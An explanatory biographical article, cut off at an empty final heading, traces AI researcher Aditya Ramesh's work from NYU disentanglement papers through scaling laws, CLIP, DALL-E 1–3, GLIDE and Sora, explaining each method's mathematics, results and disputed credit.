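# Aditya Ramesh: from New York University to DALL-E and Sora at OpenAI

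## How did Aditya Ramesh get from New York University to OpenAI, and what did he work on there first?

Aditya Ramesh is an AI researcher at OpenAI. VentureBeat's *Two years after DALL-E debut, its inventor is surprised by impact* (2023) credits him as the inventor of DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and co-inventor of its successor, DALL-E 2. The No Priors podcast episode *OpenAI's Sora team thinks we've only seen the "GPT-1 of video models"* (2024) introduces him as one of three leads of the team behind the video generator Sora.

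### Basic concepts

DALL-E and Sora are generative models, which are trained to produce new data, such as images or text, that resemble their training data. Each is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of examples, uses backpropagation to work out which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them. Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, and the first DALL-E had 12 billion.

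A token is one unit from a fixed vocabulary into which text or an image is cut for a model to process. In text it might be a word or a piece of one. The transformer, the neural network design behind OpenAI's GPT language models, gives each token a list of numbers as its representation and updates that list layer by layer, drawing each time on the representations of other tokens. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time and predicts each token from those before it. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of single predictions:

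$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The tokens in the formula don't have to represent words. Ramesh told VentureBeat that the original DALL-E added image tokens to the language tokens of a GPT-style transformer, so that next-token prediction could also produce pictures.

A diffusion model instead learns to "undo the steps of a fixed corruption process", according to Ramesh's description, quoted in Homegrown's *Aditya Ramesh*. Each step of that process adds a little random noise to a training image, until only noise is left. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and reverses the process step by step.

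The last term is latent, a compressed numerical representation of an image or video. A color picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers to store. In 2018 Ramesh worked with a model that generated bedroom pictures of that size from latents of only 256 numbers. Most of his early research was about what those numbers control and whether a person could use them as separate dials.

### The papers with Yann LeCun

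Ramesh was at New York University (NYU) by November 2016, when a paper listed him with an address in its computer science department. No reliable public source gives the subject of his undergraduate degree, the years he studied or who supervised him. His papers show that he worked with Yann LeCun, an NYU professor and pioneer of neural networks for images, who years later criticized the approach behind Sora.

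Ramesh was fourth of five authors on *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues, 2016). An image depends on several factors. For a photograph of a face, these include the person's identity, the viewpoint and the light, but a dataset typically labels only the identity. The researchers wanted a model that would put the identity in one code, $s$, and everything else in another, $z$, using only the identity labels.

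Their system has an encoder, which compresses an image into $s$ and $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the two codes. If the system is trained on reconstruction alone, all the information may flow through $z$, leaving $s$ empty. To prevent this, the researchers also had the decoder combine the $z$ of one image with the $s$ of an image from a different class. A separate network, the discriminator, then checked whether the result looked like a real member of the class that $s$ came from, a test the result would fail if $s$ were empty.

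The method trains against a discriminator, an idea taken from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so each pushes the other to improve. On a set of 672 video-game characters, the method separated identity from pose well, even for characters that were not in the training data. It did worse on photographs of objects, where it had only 25 identities to train on and reconstructed planes badly.

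In June 2018, Ramesh and LeCun took up a more mathematical problem in *Backpropagation for Implicit Spectral Densities*. Many systems that learn without labels maximize a likelihood, the probability (or density) that the model assigns to the training data. Writing that likelihood as a formula usually requires strong assumptions. A GAN has no such formula, though its generator still makes some images more likely than others. Ramesh and LeCun built a tool, spectral backpropagation, to optimize this implicit likelihood directly. Applying it to GANs, they found that a generator could assign very high likelihood to nonsensical images, so high likelihood does not guarantee quality. They also found that certain directions in the latent space matched roughly separate features of the image.

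That second finding became the subject of a paper with Youngduck Choi of Yale University. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, asked how to find such directions without any labels. Let $G$ be the generator, which turns a latent $z$ into an image, and let $J$ be its Jacobian at $z$, the table of how fast each pixel changes as each latent number changes. A tiny step in direction $v$ changes the image by $Jv$, and the size of that change is

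$$\lVert Jv\rVert=\sqrt{v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v}$$

The unit-length direction that changes the image most is the leading eigenvector of the matrix $J^{\top}J$. Each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest change among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

The mathematics guarantees that these directions have distinct effects, but not that a person would recognize the effects as meaningful. In practice, they often were. When the researchers followed the leading eigenvector in small steps through the latent space of the bedroom model, the camera angle changed smoothly while the contents of the room stayed the same. On faces, such paths varied hair length, hair color or the direction the head was turned. But the order of the eigenvectors depended on the starting point, so the leading one might turn the head at one point and change hair color at another.

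Their remedy was a regularizer, an extra penalty during training that pushes the eigenvectors into line with the coordinate axes of the latent space, so that each latent number works as its own dial. For the leading eigenvector, with estimated components $\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_m$, the penalty is

$$R=-\hat v_1^2+\hat v_2^2+\dots+\hat v_m^2=1-2\hat v_1^2$$

where the second form follows because the vector has length one. The penalty is lowest when the whole vector lies along the first axis. Among the uses that Ramesh and colleagues gave for such control was robotics, where a vision system may need to determine an object's orientation whatever the light or viewpoint.

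Another machine learning researcher named Aditya Ramesh publishes with Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is known for his work on recurrent neural networks. Online publication lists mix the two men's papers, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by co-author. The DALL-E researcher published with LeCun in his NYU years, and afterwards with OpenAI colleagues such as Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever.

### The move to OpenAI

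Ramesh probably joined OpenAI between mid-2018 and mid-2019, judging by his listed affiliations. The June 2018 paper lists him at NYU. The version of the spectral regularizer paper in the 2019 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning lists him at OpenAI, with a footnote describing the research as a "continuation of work done at New York University". No reliable public source gives the exact date, the position he was hired into or his own account of the move.

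Ramesh worked on several projects in his early time at OpenAI. With Heewoo Jun and five other colleagues, he wrote a paper on distribution augmentation, a way to train a generative model on altered copies of its data, with the type of alteration as an extra input. *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models* (2025) still cites it. He also had a small part in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model of 2020. According to the list of contributions in Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, he experimented with "loss scaling strategies for pretraining", and Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, advised him on his work.

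Large models do much of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers to save memory and time, but many of the tiny corrections computed during training would round to zero in that format. Loss scaling, in the usual sense of the term, multiplies the error by a large constant to keep these corrections in range, then divides them by the same constant to restore their true size before updating the parameters. It is unrelated to scaling laws, the subject of Ramesh's next documented project.

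### Scaling laws beyond language

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. OpenAI researchers had already found such laws for language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked whether they held for other kinds of data. They trained autoregressive transformers on images of 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, on video, on images paired with captions, and on school-style mathematics problems, and compared the results with existing figures for language. One formula fitted nearly everywhere:

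$$L(x)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The quantity being increased, $x$, is the number of parameters, the amount of computation or, in a few cases, the amount of data. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large $x$ became because the data are partly random. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as $x$ grows. The constant $x_0$ sets the curve's position, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls.

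The exponents for computation differed a good deal between kinds of data. The last column below is calculated from these exponents, since multiplying $x$ by ten multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-\alpha}$.

| Data | Exponent $\alpha$ for compute | Reducible loss left after tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | 90% (of the whole loss) |
| Images, 8×8 | 0.19 | 65% |
| Images, 16×16 | 0.16 | 69% |
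| Images, 32×32 | 0.10 | 79% |
| Video | 0.14 | 72% |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 68% |

Language is a special case because the researchers could not yet estimate its irreducible loss, so they treated all of the loss as reducible in the fit.

For 32×32 images, for example, the fitted formula is $L(C)=2.21+(C/3.6\times10^{-9})^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). At one petaflop-day, the reducible loss (the second term) is about 0.143 and the total loss is about 2.353. At ten petaflop-days, the reducible loss falls to 0.114 and the total to 2.324. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by a fifth but the total by little more than 1%. Halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times the compute.

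Henighan and colleagues had evidence that scaling up image models remained worthwhile even where the generative loss had almost flattened out. When they trained their image models further to classify pictures, classification kept improving smoothly with model size. Much of what matters about an image's content apparently lies in the last small part of the reducible loss. They also extrapolated to video and forecast that near-perfect prediction of the sixteenth frame of a small, low-resolution clip would take a model of about ten trillion parameters.

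The captioned-image experiments are the closest to what Ramesh did next. Each training sequence joined a caption of up to 128 tokens to the color values of a 32×32 image, and separate models learned to go from text to image and from image to text. The researchers also measured how much an image helped in predicting its caption, and found that for their best models, a 32×32 image was worth two or three words.

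According to the paper's list of contributions, Ramesh advised on multimodal modeling (text and images together) and optimization with Radford, and curated the image datasets with Jun. Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan and Mor Katz ran most of the experiments on images, video, mathematics and captions, and Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research.

One of the paper's conclusions, that the best model size grows as roughly the 0.7 power of compute, has not lasted. By that rule, a model given ten times the compute should be five times larger but trained on only twice as many tokens. The researchers noticed that their trends for data and for compute would eventually contradict each other, and suspected that the balance might change. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found with its Chinchilla language model that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The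 broader method has held up better. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) fitted power laws of the same family to a newer type of image generator, which predicts a whole picture at successively finer resolutions.

### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, scores how well any sentence fits any picture, rather than generating data like the models in the scaling-laws work. It places images and captions in one shared space, so that matching pairs lie close together.

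In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) wanted to avoid a limit of the image classifiers of the time, which learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labeled examples. They instead used text that already accompanied pictures on the internet. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs per query.

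At first they trained a model to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly because captions vary so widely. A simpler version that predicted a caption's words without their order learned to recognize objects three times as efficiently. They then replaced word prediction with matching captions to images, which improved efficiency another fourfold.

This last approach is contrastive training. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector of length one. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the program computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$, which is larger the more closely their vectors point the same way. The loss for image $i$ is

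$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true caption among all $N$ candidates. The temperature $\tau$, which is also adjusted during training, controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the best match. A second term does the same for each caption across all the images, and the loss averages the two. Minimizing it pulls true pairs together and pushes false ones apart. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion false pairings.

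A trained CLIP can classify a test's images without having seen any labeled examples from that test, which the researchers called "zero-shot" classification. The user writes each category into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors. CLIP then picks the category whose vector is nearest the image's. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy. That matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known classifier from 2015 that had trained on 1.28 million labeled ImageNet pictures.

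The previous zero-shot result on ImageNet was 11.5%, from a 2017 system called Visual N-Grams, but contrastive training was not solely responsible for the jump to CLIP's 76.2%. Radford and colleagues pointed out that CLIP had ten times the data, probably over a thousand times the training compute, and a transformer design that did not exist when the older system came out. Choosing better sentences and averaging across 80 of them also added almost five percentage points. CLIP's score was still well below the 88.4% that the best conventionally trained systems had reached by then. CLIP was weak at counting objects, reading satellite images and recognizing traffic signs, some of which people do easily without special training.

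Ramesh is fourth of the twelve authors on the CLIP paper, which lists Radford and Jong Wook Kim first as equal contributors. There is no public statement of what Ramesh did on CLIP, and his place in the author list doesn't show it.

CLIP's benchmark results are now dated, but other researchers have built widely on the model. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which presents a method for showing which parts of an image and a sentence account for a CLIP score, cites models based on CLIP, some that search video and others that outline objects named in a phrase. OpenAI developed CLIP alongside DALL-E and used it from the start to rank the pictures DALL-E produced.

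## What did Ramesh build with DALL-E and DALL-E 2, and who shares the credit?

OpenAI announced DALL-E on January 5, 2021, together with CLIP. The name combines the painter Salvador Dalí with the film robot WALL-E. Programs that drew pictures from captions already existed, but researchers had mostly trained them on small collections such as MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues asked whether small datasets and models were holding the field back. They trained a 12-billion-parameter transformer on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet.

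### How DALL-E works

A transformer that worked directly on pixels would have needed far too much memory. It would also have used much of its capacity for fine texture instead of the larger shapes that make objects recognizable.

The researchers therefore began with a discrete autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into tokens and rebuilds the image from them. Its encoder turns the 196,608 numbers of a 256-by-256 color picture into a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192. The sequence is shorter by a factor of

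$$\frac{256\times256\times3}{32\times32}=\frac{196{,}608}{1{,}024}=192$$

The saving in bits is about 118-fold, because a token takes 13 bits and a color value only 8. The compression blurs fur, thin lines and the writing on shop signs. Ramesh told VentureBeat that a main influence on DALL-E was VQ-VAE, a method Aaron van den Oord of DeepMind had pioneered for cutting images into tokens.

Training the autoencoder posed a problem, because backpropagation needs quantities that change gradually, and picking one token out of 8,192 is all or nothing. During training, the decoder instead received a weighted blend of all the options. If the encoder gives option $k$ the score $\ell_k$, and $g_k$ is random noise, its weight in the blend is

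$$w_k=\frac{e^{(\ell_k+g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The researchers gradually lowered the temperature $\tau$ from 1 to 1/16, which pushed the blend toward a single choice.

In the second stage, they froze the autoencoder and trained the transformer on each caption and its image as one sequence. The caption takes up to 256 tokens and the image always takes 1,024. The transformer predicts each image token from the whole caption and the image tokens before it.

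A user supplies a caption, the transformer generates the image tokens one after another, and the decoder turns them into pixels. OpenAI usually generated 512 candidates for each caption and used CLIP to pick the best matches. Quality improved clearly up to about 32 candidates and more slowly after that.

Ramesh and colleagues said the hardest part of the project was training beyond a billion parameters with 16-bit numbers. Ordinary loss scaling, which Ramesh had worked on for GPT-3, uses one constant for the whole network. In DALL-E, the corrections varied too much in size across the network for a single constant to work, so the researchers gave each of its 128 blocks its own constant.

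### The test against DF-GAN

The researchers compared DALL-E with DF-GAN, one of the best earlier systems, using 1,000 MS-COCO captions and one image from each system per caption. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged every pair. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic 90.0% of the time and a better match for the caption 93.3% of the time.

DF-GAN had the advantage of training on MS-COCO, whose captions were not used to train DALL-E. But DALL-E benefited from selection, since by the paper's standard procedure its image was the one CLIP ranked highest out of 512. On FID, an automatic measure of how closely generated images statistically resemble real ones, DALL-E came within two points of the best earlier system on MS-COCO, but was nearly 40 points worse than the leading system on a specialized set of bird photographs.

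DALL-E also did not reliably match descriptions to the right objects. When prompted for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals. This weakness persisted in DALL-E 2 and shaped the design of DALL-E 3.

### What GLIDE changed

By the time OpenAI published the DALL-E paper, Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal were already working on diffusion models there. Ramesh joined them as one of three equal contributors to GLIDE, a diffusion model that generates images from text. The team trained it on the same dataset as DALL-E, with about the same amount of computation (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). GLIDE was smaller, with 3.5 billion parameters, plus 1.5 billion in a second model that enlarged the images from 64 to 256 pixels a side.

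At each denoising step, GLIDE makes two estimates of the noise in the picture, one using the caption $c$ and one using a blank caption $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon(x_t\mid c)=\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Setting $s=1$ gives the ordinary estimate, while $s=3$, the setting in the main human tests, triples the caption's influence. Higher values of $s$ make pictures more realistic but more alike. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans had invented the technique, called classifier-free guidance, for models that draw from category labels. The GLIDE team adapted it to text by training the model further with 20% of the captions blanked out. Ramesh told VentureBeat that when Nichol first tried it, "none of us were expecting such a drastic improvement".

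Nichol and colleagues also tried steering the model with CLIP. This improved its CLIP scores, but people preferred the pictures from classifier-free guidance for both realism and fit to the caption. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was producing images that the scoring model wrongly rated highly.

Human judges preferred GLIDE to DALL-E 87% of the time for realism and 69% for fit to the caption, even though only DALL-E had CLIP choosing its best attempts. To check whether DALL-E lost only because its autoencoder blurred its images, the researchers passed GLIDE's images through the same autoencoder. Judges still preferred GLIDE 66% of the time for realism and 61% for fit to the caption. GLIDE could also do inpainting, in which a user erases part of a picture and describes what should fill the gap.

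### How DALL-E 2 works

DALL-E 2, announced in April 2022, combined GLIDE's diffusion method with CLIP's shared space for images and text. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, called the design unCLIP, because it runs CLIP's image encoder backwards. Let $y$ be the caption, $x$ the picture and $z$ the vector that CLIP would give that picture. Then

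$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

The prior is a model that generates a plausible CLIP image vector from the caption. The decoder, a diffusion model, turns that vector into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models enlarge the picture, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side.

CLIP already turns captions into vectors in the same space as images, but Ramesh explained that a caption's vector never quite matches the vector of a particular image, because countless images fit any one caption. The prior picks one of the possible image vectors. In a test with small models, people preferred the version with a prior to one that worked directly from caption vectors 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% of the time for fit to the caption. The second figure has a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the prior's benefit there is uncertain.

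The team built both an autoregressive prior and a diffusion prior, and the diffusion version worked better for less computation. It receives a noisy copy $z^{(t)}$ of the image vector and learns to recover the clean one by minimizing the average of

$$\lVert f_\theta(z^{(t)},t,y)-z\rVert^2$$

When making a picture, it generates two vectors and keeps the one closer to the caption's own.

Most of the decoder came from GLIDE. The researchers kept GLIDE's architecture, text encoder and classifier-free guidance, and added inputs for the CLIP vector. They hoped the text encoder would capture information that CLIP misses, such as which color belongs to which object, but it helped little.

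CLIP's space also allowed a kind of editing similar to what Ramesh had studied at NYU, where he looked for directions in a GAN's latent space that changed one feature of an image at a time. Finding such directions takes "luck and diligent manual examination", according to the DALL-E 2 paper. With CLIP, a user can describe the direction in words. To modernize a house, for example, the program subtracts the vector for "a photo of a victorian house" from the vector for "a photo of a modern house", turns the image's vector part of the way toward the result, and decodes it.

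### DALL-E 2 against GLIDE

In the human tests, judges compared pairs of images for realism and fit to the caption. For diversity, they compared two grids of 16 images that the systems made from the same caption. The table shows how often judges preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE, with margins of error of about three percentage points.

| Quality judged | With autoregressive prior | With diffusion prior |
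|---|---|---|
| Realism | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Fit to the caption | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Diversity | 62.6% | 70.5% |

The better version of DALL-E 2 roughly matched GLIDE on realism, followed captions less closely and produced clearly more varied images. The variety comes from its two-stage design. Turning up GLIDE's guidance makes its pictures converge on the same camera angle, colors and sizes. In DALL-E 2, the prior determines much of the scene before guidance acts on the decoder, so the samples stay varied. GLIDE had already achieved much of the improvement in realism that the public saw between DALL-E and DALL-E 2.

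Ramesh and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in DALL-E 2's design. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 mixed up the colors more than GLIDE did, probably because a CLIP vector records which objects and attributes are present but not which attributes belong to which objects. It also garbled written words. CLIP's vector may not hold exact spelling, and the tokens that encode a caption hide the letters inside words. Crowded scenes such as Times Square lacked detail, which the researchers attributed to starting from a 64-by-64-pixel image.

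### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) lists Ramesh first among four primary authors, followed by Mikhail Pavlov, Gabriel Goh and Scott Gray. It also names seven supporting authors, including Mark Chen and Ilya Sutskever. The paper on the first DALL-E begins with the same four names and gives Ramesh as its contact. Neither document says who led the project or who did which part.

VentureBeat called Ramesh DALL-E's inventor and DALL-E 2's co-inventor, and PetaPixel's *DALL-E Creator is ‘Surprised’ at AI Image Generator’s Impact* (2023) called him DALL-E's "creator". But according to a biography of Chen, who later became OpenAI's chief research officer, Chen led the team that created DALL-E. Both could be true if Chen managed the team while Ramesh led the research, though the credit lists do not confirm this. Chen is listed last on both the GLIDE and DALL-E 2 papers, where machine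 learning papers often list a senior researcher. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of a team of three, but DALL-E had four primary authors and DALL-E 2 had five researchers behind it.

OpenAI credited those five (Ramesh, Dhariwal, Nichol, Casey Chu and Chen) under "Research Advancements". The paper marks the first four as equal contributors, so Ramesh being listed first shouldn't count for much. OpenAI listed another 21 people for engineering, design, product and prototyping, and a separate group for safety, policy and operations.

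Individual contributions are harder to establish, but some are on record. Nichol and Dhariwal contributed the diffusion work, and Nichol was the first to try the guidance method that made GLIDE succeed. Rewon Child, a supporting author of DALL-E, had earlier led work on the sparse transformer that DALL-E used. Chen had led Image GPT, which showed in 2020 that a GPT-style network could generate images. Jong Wook Kim wrote the software package for CLIP, the model that ranked DALL-E's pictures.

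On this evidence, Ramesh was probably the lead researcher on DALL-E and was one of four equal lead contributors to DALL-E 2. It is fair to call him the inventor of DALL-E only if one adds that OpenAI named three other primary authors.

### Artists, misuse and the phased release

Ramesh told VentureBeat in January 2023 that he had expected the technology to become useful to consumers but was "still surprised by how quickly". He had thought DALL-E 2 would be just an update. He now expected image generation to have an "iPhone-like moment".

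Ramesh described the aim as a "creative copilot" for artists, comparable to Codex, OpenAI's model for helping programmers. He said some artists were using DALL-E to try out ideas in minutes or hours that would otherwise have taken hours or days to explore.

In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that developers had all but abandoned individual rights and consent. She said current systems were "essentially stealing artists' concepts" and offering artists no recourse. Ramesh addressed a different complaint, that the model keeps a database of pictures and pastes pieces of them together. He said it learns abstract representations of concepts and doesn't use the training images when it generates an image.

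That is a good answer to the collage theory, but it doesn't address Mitchell's objection, which was about how companies got the pictures. Image models can also memorize particular training images. The GLIDE team had checked for this by generating pictures for 30,000 training captions and inspecting those closest to the originals, and found no faithful copies. They tested a small, filtered version of GLIDE, so the result is weak evidence about DALL-E 2.

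The papers Ramesh co-wrote discuss misuse more directly than he did in his interview. Nichol and colleagues warned that GLIDE would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. They kept the full model private and released one with 300 million parameters, after removing pictures of people and many violent images and hate symbols from its training data. In their tests, the released model produced no recognizable images of people, but it still had biases, such as drawing more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". The DALL-E 2 paper said that better pictures raised the risks further because they carry fewer signs that a machine made them.

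OpenAI first released DALL-E 2 to selected users as a research preview. According to EPFL, a Swiss university, the company began a beta test on July 20, 2022, inviting a million people from its waiting list and offering them some free images each month, with more for sale. It opened the service to everyone that September. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and its filters blocked prompts for violent, sexual or political images. These measures don't help artists whose work is in the training data.

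### DALL-E 3 and its captions

In 2023 Ramesh, James Betker, Goh and Li Jing contributed equally to *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper on DALL-E 3. The paper attributes much of the problem of ignored words and muddled descriptions to the training captions. Text that accompanies pictures online often leaves out colors, positions and background objects, or has little to do with the picture. One photograph of a bathtub, for example, came with a scrap of text from a plumbing retailer.

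To address this, they had a language model write new captions. They trained it to predict a caption from an image's CLIP vector, then trained it further on a small set of long, detailed descriptions. They used it to caption every image in the dataset and compared image models trained on different captions. Models trained on 95% machine-written captions scored slightly higher than a model trained only on the originals when the test used ordinary captions, and much higher when it used detailed ones. The same captioning model wrote the detailed test captions, so the second test favored the new method.

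The researchers left the remaining 5% of captions in their original wording, which kept the image model from depending on the captioner's style. The model still worked best with long descriptions, but people tend to type short ones, so the researchers used GPT-4 to expand a user's request into a detailed caption before passing it to the image model.

A version of GPT-4 that can process images graded 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures as correct on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 49.0% of DALL-E 2's. With expanded prompts, the figures were 81.0% and 52.4%. On a separate test of matching colors to the right objects, DALL-E 3 scored 81.1% and DALL-E 2 scored 59.2%. Human judges also rated DALL-E 3 above the rival generator Midjourney 5.2 at following prompts, by a margin equivalent to winning about four in five comparisons.

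Betker and colleagues cautioned that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so the captions alone do not explain these gains. The model was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" because its captioner was too, and it did poorly on named plants and birds because the captioner often made up their species. Words in its images still had missing or extra letters.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that the training images came from publicly available and licensed sources, and that the company was adding the model to ChatGPT. Ramesh's next major project, Sora, reused the captioning method for video. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator with one built into GPT-4o. The new generator, which OpenAI offered to developers as GPT Image, was autoregressive, like the first DALL-E.

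## What was Ramesh's part in Sora, and what did he think it was for?

OpenAI presented Sora on February 15, 2024, as a model that could turn a written prompt into up to a minute of high-definition video. The company's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), argued that making video models bigger was a promising way to build general simulators of the physical world. Ramesh was listed last of its 13 authors.

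### How Sora works

Sora combines the two families of models that Ramesh had already worked on. In an early-2024 interview alongside Ramesh and their colleague Tim Brooks, Bill Peebles, one of Sora's leads, said it is "trained like DALL-E, but architecturally it looks more like the GPT family". Woshipm's *Sora 团队专访* ("Interview with the Sora team") transcribes the interview in full.

A separate network first compresses a video into a latent that is smaller in height, width and duration. The program then cuts the latent into spacetime patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short stretch of time. The patches serve as the transformer's tokens, although they hold continuous values and do not come from a fixed vocabulary. If the latent has $T$ frames of $H\times W$ positions, and each patch spans $t$ frames and $h\times w$ positions, the transformer receives

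$$N=\frac{T}{t}\cdot\frac{H}{h}\cdot\frac{W}{w}$$

patches. Doubling the height and width of a video therefore quadruples $N$. In a standard transformer, which compares every token with every other, that means 16 times as many comparisons, so the compression matters a great deal.

As with DALL-E 2's diffusion prior, the network learns to recover clean data, here patches, from noisy copies. OpenAI has not published its exact formula. In the usual form, $x_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the mixture at noise level $t$ (here a noise level, not a patch length). The network $f_\theta$ sees the noisy version and the caption $c$, and training minimizes the average of

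$$\lVert f_\theta(x_t,t,c)-x_0\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=a_t\,x_0+b_t\,\epsilon$$

Sora makes a video by denoising a whole grid of patches, and a decoder turns the resulting latents into pixels. It works on many frames at once. OpenAI said on its launch page, *Sora*, that this keeps a person or object the same after it has gone out of view for a while.

The size of the grid of noise patches sets the size of the output, and a grid one frame deep gives a still image. Developers of earlier systems usually cropped or trimmed their training videos to one standard format, but OpenAI trained Sora on videos in their original shapes and lengths. A comparison model that OpenAI trained on square crops sometimes left its subject partly outside the picture.

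The team trained Sora on videos paired with detailed machine-written captions, a method reused from DALL-E 3, and had a GPT model expand users' short prompts. Sora could also start from a picture or an existing clip, extend a video backward in time, or blend two unrelated videos into one.

### What emerged with scale, and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's main evidence for scaling is a set of sample videos made from the same prompt and starting noise at different points in training. The videos get markedly better as training compute increases. Unlike the scaling-laws paper Ramesh worked on in 2020, the report has no fitted formula for predicting how much better the next model would be.

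The researchers also described abilities that OpenAI called "purely phenomena of scale", because Sora's design contains no explicit rules about objects or 3D space. As the camera moved, people and scenery shifted consistently in three dimensions. Objects often persisted after being hidden or leaving the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora rendered the game's world while controlling the player.

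A collection of chosen clips is limited evidence for such a strong claim. OpenAI did not measure how often each ability appeared, and it did not disclose the model's size or other details that outsiders would need to test the explanation. Some researchers suspected that the training data included footage rendered by game engines, which would have provided many examples of consistent 3D scenes.

OpenAI acknowledged many of Sora's failures. Glass did not shatter properly, a bitten cookie might show no bite mark, objects appeared from nowhere, and long videos could lose coherence. In one clip that Xinmin (2024) described, a flat pool of red appeared on the table while the glass was still in the air. In another, archaeologists dug up a plastic chair that changed shape and moved by itself. The magazine also called a video that Ramesh had proudly posted, of an ant crawling through its nest, impressive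 at first glance but laughable on a closer look.

The company said even less about its data. Brooks told the interviewer only that it combined publicly available and licensed material. In March 2024 a reporter asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether it included YouTube videos. "I'm actually not sure about that," she answered, according to Fortune (2024), and she declined to go into detail.

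### Who led the work

OpenAI asks people to cite the Sora report as "Brooks, Peebles, et al.", which presents those two as the lead researchers. Ramesh is listed last, as Mark Chen is on the DALL-E 2 paper. This may mark seniority, though the report does not describe anyone's role. Brooks and Peebles also presented the model without him at AGI House, where they called it "the GPT-1 of video", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale*.

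In the joint interview, Peebles called himself "a lead on Sora" and Brooks called himself "a research lead". Ramesh seems to have introduced himself as a lead too. The English transcript reads "I lead Sora Team", which might suggest that he was in charge of the other two, but it contains errors, and in the Chinese translation beside it he says he is also a lead. The No Priors podcast also introduced all three as leads.

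It is fair to say that Ramesh co-led Sora, but he didn't do the same job as Brooks and Peebles. They probably directed the research day to day, while he had a more senior role over the team. His earlier work also fed into the model, as Sora's technical report cites the papers on all three versions of DALL-E.

Before Sora, Peebles and Saining Xie had published the diffusion transformer, the type of network that Sora uses. One article wrongly named Xie as an inventor of Sora. Xie, by then an assistant professor at NYU, replied that architecture is only a small part of such a system and that most of the credit belonged to OpenAI's people, data and computing power.

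Brooks left for Google DeepMind in October 2024. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Video Platform Sora's Co-Lead Tim Brooks Quits for Google DeepMind* quotes his announcement that he would work there on "video generation and world simulators". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, welcomed him by calling a world simulator a "long-standing dream", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind hires key OpenAI Sora researcher for 'world simulator' project*. Peebles stayed and led Sora through its public launch that December and the release of its successor.

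### What Ramesh and his colleagues said it was for

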